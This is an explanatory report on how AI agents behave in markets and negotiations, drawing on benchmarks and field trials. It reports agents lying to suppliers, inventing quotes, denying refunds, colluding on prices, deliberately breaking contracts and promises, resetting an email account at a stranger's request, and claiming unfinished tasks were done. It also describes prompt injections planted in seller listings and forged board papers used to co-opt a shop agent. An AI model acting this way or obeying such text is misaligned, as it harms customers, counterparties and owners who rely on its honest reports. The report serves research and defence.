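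Claude Opus 5 set a record in the solo test in July, with an average balance of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the Arena, the model invented competitors' quotes when dealing with suppliers and ignored customers' refund requests. By Andon Labs' count, it broke 11 truces with rival agents, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi broke one. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

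The broken truces show that other agents could not rely on Opus 5 to keep its agreements. This did not necessarily harm customers, who may gain when a seller abandons a price-fixing agreement.

### Does profit require misconduct?

The Arena results suggest it doesn't. OpenAI's models won or finished ahead in each contest below, held between April and July 2026.

| Finished ahead | Finished behind | Reported conduct |
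|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 started cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 always declined |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 invented quotes and broke the most truces |

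Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes the claim that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics in the first contest to Sam Altman, who is an interested party as OpenAI's chief executive. Andon Labs' report that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the later contest with Fable 5 is better evidence.

In the July contest, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54 across six runs. If both totals cover the same runs, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a run, less than 2 percent of its final balance and a small gain for treating its customers badly.

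Good conduct did not guarantee success either, since Kimi K3 broke only one truce and came last. The solo results look less reassuring than the Arena results. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both set solo records, Opus 4.7 held the top position in between, and Andon Labs has criticised all three for deception. But these models are also highly capable in other ways, such as keeping their machines stocked, so their records do not show how much of the money came from lying. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without a ban on lies and price-fixing.

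### What a simulation can show about real agents

Vending-Bench tells a model to do whatever it takes, so a model that misbehaves is partly following instructions. A model that knows it is in a simulation may also treat its rivals as pieces in a game. Its conduct there may not carry over to real work, just as people who bluff in board games aren't usually dishonest in their jobs. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation.

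That defence depends on the model always knowing when a situation is real. An agent that lies whenever it thinks nobody will be hurt could do harm if it misjudged a real negotiation with an unfamiliar counterparty. Companies will also give real agents profit targets, though in less extreme words. TechRepublic notes that agents in the test could report unfair behaviour to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. A business that sets a strict sales target and ignores complaints would create similar conditions.

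The reasons a model gives for behaving well also matter. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical actions to avoid the consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that behaves well only when it expects punishment is less trustworthy when nobody is watching. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, yet it lied to suppliers and organised cartels. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do.

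The simulation had few runs, an unusually forceful instruction and no real victims, so it does not show how often deployed agents lie or collude. But some leading models in it did both without being asked to, so a principal who wants profit within limits should state those limits. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which models pressured other AI agents they were managing. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested.

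## Can an agent cooperate and still defend itself?

An agent can cooperate and still defend itself if it deals with the same counterparty repeatedly and can see what that counterparty has done. A conditional cooperator cooperates while its counterparty does, and defends itself once the counterparty stops. Very simple programs can do this, but language models do it less reliably. In experiments, several leading models cheated partners who were keeping their side of a deal, and one was slow to stop dealing with a partner who cheated it.

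### Tit-for-tat

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs by game theorists and others played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, call it nice, retaliatory and forgiving. It never defects first, it responds to a defection by defecting in the next round, and it cooperates again once the opponent does.

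The table shows ten-round totals using the earlier payoffs: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another tit-for-tat player | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 9 | 14 |
| Defects only in the last round | 27 | 32 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but no opponent can finish more than 5 points ahead of it, however long the match lasts. It won the tournaments by earning a lot with cooperative programs and losing little to the others.

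The threat of retaliation works only if another round is likely. An opponent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 points and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so defecting raises its expected score if the chance of a next round is below two thirds.

### Forgiving mistakes

Suppose a supplier sends a shop its bicycles on time but the carrier loses them, and the shop's agent records a broken promise. If both agents play tit-for-tat, the shop's agent withholds its next payment, the supplier's agent responds by withholding the next delivery, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may end this cycle or make both agents defect every round. If random mistakes keep happening, even rarely, the two agents average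 only 2.25 points a round in the long run.

A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. It replaced tit-for-tat as the champion strategy for this game, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Payne and Alloui-Cros used a version that overlooks 10 percent of defections. If both the shop and the supplier used that version, their quarrel would last ten rounds on average.

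An opponent can exploit an agent that forgives too often. If the agent overlooks 10 percent of defections, an opponent that always defects earns 1.4 points a round, slightly more than it would earn against tit-for-tat but far less than the 3 points it would earn by cooperating. If the agent overlooks more than a third, an opponent in a long match earns more by defecting occasionally than by always cooperating. Better information reduces the need for forgiveness. A shop's agent that can check the carrier's tracking record does not have to guess whether the supplier cheated.

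### Extortion

An opponent can also exploit an agent while cooperating most of the time. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of extortion strategies, which look only at the previous round and cooperate with fixed probabilities. These probabilities hold the extorter's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff at a chosen multiple of the victim's gain:

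extorter's average − 1 = multiple × (victim's average − 1)

The table gives one strategy that enforces a multiple of 3.

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a victim who always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and defects in the other 4. The extorter averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points a round and the victim (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Their gains above 1 point are 2.73 and 0.91, the intended ratio of 3 to 1. A victim who always defects ends up with 1 point a round. Full cooperation is therefore the victim's best reply, and it also gives the extorter its highest score.

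With a multiple of 5, the extorter's best average rises to 3.94 and the victim's falls to 1.59. As the multiple grows, the victim's best score approaches 1 and the reason to cooperate disappears, which limits how greedy an extorter can be. A multiple of 1 is fair, and Press and Dyson show that tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it.

An agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score is easy to extort. In Press and Dyson's numerical experiments, such players learned to cooperate fully and gave the extorter its maximum score. A longer memory doesn't help, because the extorter can enforce the ratio whatever the victim does.

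The victim can still refuse to cooperate. When tit-for-tat meets the extorter in the table, both end up defecting permanently and get 1 point each. The extorter makes no profit, but the victim gets 0.91 points a round less than it would by submitting. Press and Dyson liken this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extorter might respond by offering fairer terms. It achieves nothing against an extorter that has fixed its strategy, so a program that cannot change its strategy has the same advantage as one of Schelling's committed negotiators.

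People sometimes give in to extortionate programs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer opponents. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

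### Why generosity can spread

A strategy that wins individual matches can do badly in a population, because it also has to play against copies of itself. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies a family of generous strategies that work like extortion in reverse. With these strategies, either both players get the full payoff from cooperation, or the generous player falls further short of it than the opponent does.

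The table shows how the extorter with a multiple of 3 would score in long matches, alongside a generous agent that always falls short by 1.5 times as much as its opponent.

| | Against a generous agent | Against an extorter |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous agent earns** | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| **Extorter earns** | 1.86 | 1.00 |

The generous agent loses to the extorter by 1.29 to 1.86. But whichever type it meets, it earns more than an extorter would in its place. If principals gradually switch to the agents that earn the most, the extorters disappear.

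Generous agents can survive among constant defectors only if there are enough of them. A lone generous agent of this kind would average 0.86 points against constant defectors, less than the 1 point the defectors get from one another. Generous agents would outscore the defectors once more than one in eleven agents in the population were generous.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations in which players tended to copy more successful players. Populations of 100 that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. When the simulations allowed every strategy that responds to the previous round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortion flourished only in very small populations.

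Their result also limits how generous an agent should be. In a large population, other strategies can displace a generous one if its payoff falls short by more than about twice as much as its opponent's. It therefore has to reduce defectors' payoffs somewhat, even if its own falls further. However, University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness* reports that later work by Stewart and Plotkin found selfish strategies could do better in large populations when the available payoffs varied.

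### Models that kept cooperating with defectors

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into evolving populations of this sort. Most of their tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each phase, the players with better scores gained copies and the others lost them. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile when that chance is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent.

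In the longest matches, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 87.6 percent of its moves, and its numbers grew from two to three. When the chance of a match ending was 75 percent, it cooperated even more often, in 95.7 percent of its moves, although defectors were taking over the population, and it was extinct by the third phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2.2 percent of its moves and finished with 16 of the 24 places.

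The two models' average scores in that tournament were close, at 2.17 and 2.21 points a move, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The extinction therefore reflects their severe selection rule as much as the size of GPT-4o-mini's losses. Forgiveness was not always a handicap. In another tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was more forgiving than GPT-4o-mini but finished with five copies, while GPT-4o-mini had three.

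All these models are old, and newer ones rarely cooperate blindly in one-off games. More recent experiments have found a different problem, in which models cheat partners who would have kept cooperating.

### Keeping a contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which two agents negotiate a contract and then have to carry it out. In the main version, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks and the caterer delivers in the even weeks. Only the other side's reaction stops either of them from breaking the contract.

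The researchers define three policies, each of which otherwise earns as much as it can.

| Policy | While the other side complies | After the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Keeps the contract | Keeps the contract |
| Exploiter | Breaks the contract | Breaks the contract |
| Conditional complier | Keeps the contract | Stops paying or delivering |

In ContractSim, an exploiting caterer takes the payments and delivers nothing, while an exploiting customer never pays. The conditional complier is stricter than tit-for-tat because it never resumes cooperation. That is risky because ingredients can spoil, arrive short or rise in price without the customer seeing it. Even when both sides were conditional compliers, the caterer broke the contract in 2.8 percent of games, presumably through bad luck.

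A contract can allow for accidents, for example by adding a missed delivery to the next week's order. Language models did not include such clauses unless prompted, and the contracts that included them were not much easier to keep.

To test conduct separately from negotiating skill, the researchers gave three models 180 ready-made contracts and told them to maximise their own payoff. The next table shows how the models behaved as caterers when the customer was a conditional complier.

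| Caterer | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.00 |

Across both roles, the models defected against cooperative counterparties in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It usually withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived. By then the caterer had no deliveries left to withhold, so complying conditionally did not protect it. Tit-for-tat is vulnerable in the same way to an opponent who knows which round is last.

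The models defected about as often when the contracts were easier to keep, so difficult terms were not the main reason for the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 percent of the caterers'. In one deliberate case, a Claude Opus 5 caterer stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs.

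The models were better at protecting themselves. When an exploiter cheated them, they responded in kind in at least 89.5 percent of games. But Claude Opus 5 was slow to withdraw. As a customer, it complied in 22 percent of its turns after the caterer had cheated, and as a caterer it lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped buying ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a caterer with the same kind of customer.

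Claude Opus 5 cheated cooperative customers more often than the other two models did and lost the most to customers who cheated it. GPT-5.6 Sol protected itself well but was the least trustworthy customer. A test has to measure both losses and honesty to show whether a model is easily cheated and whether it cheats others.

When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but payoffs also fell significantly. With both instructions, the customers' payoffs fell towards that of a conditional complier, so they lost roughly what cheating had gained them. The caterers' payoffs fell well below that level, which suggests that they were also worse at planning within the contract's terms.

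A principal who looks only at the profit from one contract might therefore prefer an agent without such instructions. But that advantage depends on the counterparty trusting the agent. A caterer that expected GPT-5.6 Sol to withhold the last payment could demand the money in advance or refuse the order.

### Broken promises and repeated lies

Cooperation also depends on whether agents can believe what others say they will do. In Vending-Bench, agents broke truces with their rivals. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler promises by giving nine models one-off games in which every player had publicly announced a move. The models could then privately choose a different move, and did so in 56.6 percent of cases on average. Most of these deviations served their own interest.

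In one of the games, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Everyone does better if all order the cheap meal than if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive meal because the others share its cost. A diner who announces "cheap" and then orders "expensive" raises everyone else's share of the bill.

When they broke a promise, most of the models usually did not acknowledge it in their written reasoning. One possible reason is that the researchers had assigned the announcements, and a model may not treat a promise it never chose to make as its own.

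In a second experiment, agents made their own promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. When they broke their word, they had often planned to do so before the announcement. In the conditions where lying was most common, more than 90 percent of the breaches were planned.

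No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups of identical agents, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but broke it 61.9 percent of the time in another. In the restaurant game, all the Claude agents lied in the first round, but only 6 percent lied in the second, after seeing the results. GPT-5.2 agents lied at least 90 percent of the time in every round.

An agent can break a promise without trying to exploit anyone. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than groups of GPT-5.2 agents.

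The Llama agents did much worse in mixed groups because they tended to treat other models' announcements as true. The table shows average payoffs in the restaurant game for one Llama agent that announced first, playing with four agents of another model. If all five had ordered the expensive meal, each would have earned 2.00.

| Other four agents | Llama agent's payoff | Other agents' average payoff |
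|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The other agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the agents could see every past action and rated one another's trustworthiness. The Llama agent believed the announcements too readily, and it did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

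Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents soon began to tell the truth about their plans, which were to order the expensive meal. Honesty made them predictable and their trust in one another rose, but they still didn't cooperate, and their payoffs stayed at 2.00. The payoff gaps were much smaller in the other games. Shi and colleagues also warn against using their rates to estimate deception by agents in real use.

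### Rules that make cooperation pay

Changing the rules of a game can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes in CoopEval, using the same six models and four social dilemmas as in their tests of one-off games.

- **Repetition:** the same agents play again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners each round but can see a new partner's record.
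- **Mediation:** agents may let a mediator choose for them. Its published plan might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 3 points. A lone defector then keeps 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 3 points, which is more than the 1 point from defecting too.

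In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and a sufficiently detailed form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, but their results differed widely. In the table, 0 is again the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average with all six models | After the population adapts |
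|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competitive pressure brought cooperation close to the maximum when combined with repetition, mediation or contracts, as Stewart and Plotkin's work would suggest, but made the outcome slightly worse when there was no such mechanism. However, the simulation only selected among the six models and did not train new ones to look for weaknesses in the rules.

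Reputation worked poorly, which matters for open markets, where an agent may seldom meet the same counterparty twice. The models rarely cooperated with partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more history made the results worse.

A mechanism can also raise the average score while leaving one agent open to exploitation. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. Claude's score rose to 0.80 once the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

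CoopEval's contracts worked better than ContractSim's partly because the agents could not evade them. CoopEval's simulation transferred the agreed points automatically, whereas a ContractSim customer could withhold the last payment. Contracts between real agents would work this well only if a court, a platform or a payment system could collect the money.

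## How can an agent be turned against the person it serves?

An outsider can turn an agent against the person it serves by getting it to act on a false claim or a disguised command. In a simulated market, sellers did this to weaker models through the text of their listings. In real trials, office workers and journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its stock, and another agent damaged its own email account when someone other than its owner asked it to. Stronger models resist many of these tricks, but even a very capable agent can mistake an impostor for its owner if it has no way to check.

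Co-option means getting an agent to serve an outsider's ends while it still nominally acts for its principal. First, the outsider's words reach the agent, for example in a message, a listing or a document. The agent then gives those words too much weight, perhaps by treating a seller's claim as a fact or a stranger's request as an order. Finally, it uses its principal's money, information or authority for the outsider's benefit.

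Suppose the bicycle seller's listing falsely states that the marketplace requires buyers' agents to disclose their highest price. The buyer's agent believes this, reveals its $100 limit and ends up paying $99. This differs from poor negotiation, where an agent reveals its limit just because the seller asks. This agent would have kept its limit secret if the seller hadn't made up the rule.

A shopping agent has to read listings, so sellers can always put claims in front of it. If its judgement is poor, it may believe false claims, and how much it can then lose depends on what its principal lets it do.

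### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

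utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Meeting that request is worth $22, so paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $12, while paying $9 at one without music gives −$9. A business that lies about what it offers can therefore do more harm than one that overcharges by a few dollars.

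The agents could serve their customers well when nobody tried to trick them. When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total utility possible. With a more realistic keyword search, the leading models still beat a shopper who chooses among restaurants with the right menu on price alone.

Bansal and colleagues then tested what happened when a business put manipulative text in its description. Their six strategies include an honest description for comparison.

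| Strategy | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Control | Honest information |
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and claims of popularity |
| Loss aversion | Frightening claims about competitors |
| Basic prompt injection | Text disguised as a system instruction to choose this business |
| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency notice that accused competitors of serious wrongdoing |

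A prompt injection is text that an outsider writes to pass for an instruction the agent should obey. When customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or on the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, both the weaker and the stronger injection often redirected all payments to the business that used it. The two open models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these strategies. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.

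The formula made resistance easier than in real life. Only fit and price counted, so an agent that ignored every award and review lost nothing. Real diners care about quality, and an agent that ignored all awards and reviews would also miss the honest ones.

Strong models may also be less safe in larger groups. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a later test of many interacting agents. It reports that even leading models such as GPT-5 struggled because single malicious messages spread through the network. An agent that distrusts a stranger's listing may still trust the same claim when a familiar agent passes it on.

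### Taking the first offer

A seller can also profit from an agent's habits without lying. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than it could gain by improving its offer. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference.

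An agent that resists deception may still shop carelessly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation better than any other model, yet in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time.

Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, but it costs the customer money when a better offer is still on its way. If one restaurant instantly offers the $11 dish for $14 and another offers it for $10 a few seconds later, an agent that has already paid loses its customer $4. A business that knows agents do this has more reason to buy faster software than to lower its prices.

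When the restaurant search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this test, so its result may understate what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

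Bansal and colleagues suspect the two problems are connected. An agent that talks to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal early, and if it tends to accept early proposals, it will often accept a poor one.

Training can correct this kind of mistake. In the multi-buyer market that Liu and colleagues studied, the untrained seller once committed to a buyer who opened at $10.50 because the other two had opened slightly lower. It never contacted the other two, so it didn't learn that one of them had a budget of $40.11, while the buyer it chose had only $25.40. After training, the seller treated the opening offers as uninformative and asked all three buyers for the full list price before deciding whom to pursue.

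### Do newer models choose more carefully?

Most of the models in *Magentic Marketplace* are now old. The closest evidence for newer ones comes from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and showed every model each set of hotels in two different orders. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, so a booking site could control nearly all their purchases by changing the order. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves.

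Those 23 models still differed in what they bought. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini spent $393. Some small models hardly reacted to price until it reached about $200. A hotel that knew which model a customer used could raise the price of a $150 room to nearly $200 with little risk of losing the booking.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller can gain from a single sentence of marketing. They showed a model two matching products, added the sentence to one of them and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, products with any of six kinds of sentence won at least 95 percent of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel the sentence's effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a pair of $100 headphones.

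Some of that influence may be reasonable, since a careful shopper might pay a little more for a real bestseller. But one of the largest effects came from describing one product as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and its rival as returned by 1 in 10. The two descriptions give the same information, so an agent that pays extra for the first product is responding only to the wording. The audit used mostly older models, including GPT-4o, and the effects varied across models.

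PriceBench and the marketing audit both show a model all its options at once, so they do not test whether 2026 models still accept the first proposal when offers arrive one at a time. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* does find that current leading models usually complete their tasks but often accept poor deals, even when instructed to act in the user's best interest.

### A shop that gave its stock away

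Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by Claudius, a Claude agent that initially used Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

Employees talked Claudius into many discount codes and some free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It did refuse to supply harmful goods or information. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

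The company then moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It added software to track customers, a display of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. Prices and waiting times went up, but they were more realistic, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared.

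A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so these replaced some of the earlier discounts and giveaways. Anthropic notes that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

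In the improved shop, Claudius could still lose track of who was in charge. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, to have the votes of an entire part of the company. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one. It announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job, and the people running the project had to step in.

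In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test both versions in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, reports that the older Claudius followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a temporary giveaway. A colleague then accused Claudius of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

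The newer version, with Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet history produced a forged company document and fake board minutes. According to these papers, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, who discussed it and gave in, and everything became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because the long conversations filled its working memory. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models ordinary Claude users get. Both problems could have made the forged papers more convincing. But an agent with a known owner could have checked them by sending the owner one message.

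These trials are a poor guide to how often a real shop would suffer such losses. The customers were trying to break the agent for fun, and some were experts at it. A shop open to the public would have fewer such customers, but they would have more to gain if the goods were valuable.

A later agent did better against one forgery. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used a fake letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. The staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have objected to the goods rather than spotted the forgery.

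Vendo also refused when a staff member told it to shut down and hand control to a human. Whether it was right to refuse depends on who was asking, since an owner must be able to stop an agent but a stranger should not be able to. In its ordinary work, the agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

### Obeying people who are not the owner

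A shopkeeping agent can lose stock and money, but an agent with access to email and files can do other kinds of damage. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report that twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six such agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, through an open-source program called OpenClaw. Each had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also reach it by email or on the chat service Discord.

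In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails and, after more pressure, suggested resetting its whole email account on the machine. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail.

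Ash paused before a drastic step, which is usually a good safeguard, but it asked the person making the request to confirm instead of its owner. It also did not properly check that the secret was gone. The owner lost a working email system to protect a stranger's password, and the password may still not have been safe.

Shapira and colleagues also found agents that disclosed sensitive information, fell for false identities or lost partial control of their systems. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed it had not. An owner who relied on the agent's reports might not discover the damage.

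The researchers wanted to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. That advice suits a personal assistant but would not help an agent that sells, buys or negotiates, because its job is to deal with strangers.

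### What better judgement cannot fix

One way to sort these failures is by whether a shrewder agent with the same information and powers would have avoided them.

| Failure | What would have helped most |
|---|---|
| Accepting the first proposal without waiting for others | Better judgement |
| Giving a staff discount to nearly every customer | Better judgement |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a seller's listing | Better judgement, with limits on spending in case it fails |
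| Accepting forged board papers | A way to verify who issued them |
| Resetting an email account for someone who is not the owner | A rule that only the owner can approve it |

Better models and training should keep reducing the failures of judgement. An agent can avoid the first two mistakes without outside information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already ignored most commands in a listing. Anthropic's guidance for Claude treats a command in a seller's message only as information about the seller, so the agent does not need to know who wrote it.

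Impersonation is harder to defend against because the agent may be unable to tell who is writing to it. In one episode of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, the Chinese model GLM-5 posed as a teammate to obtain a rival's strategy. An agent in the rival's position can ask questions and look for inconsistencies, but this won't expose an impostor who knows enough to write exactly what a real teammate would. Refusing every request would protect the strategy, but the agent would lose any help from a real teammate. A verified account or a digital signature would let the agent confirm the sender's identity.

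Even when an agent knows who someone is, it still has to know what that person is allowed to do. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the identity that an account displays from verified authority. A shop's agent may be certain that it is talking to a particular journalist and still need to know whether journalists can set prices. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace could still have lied about their awards even if their names had been verified.

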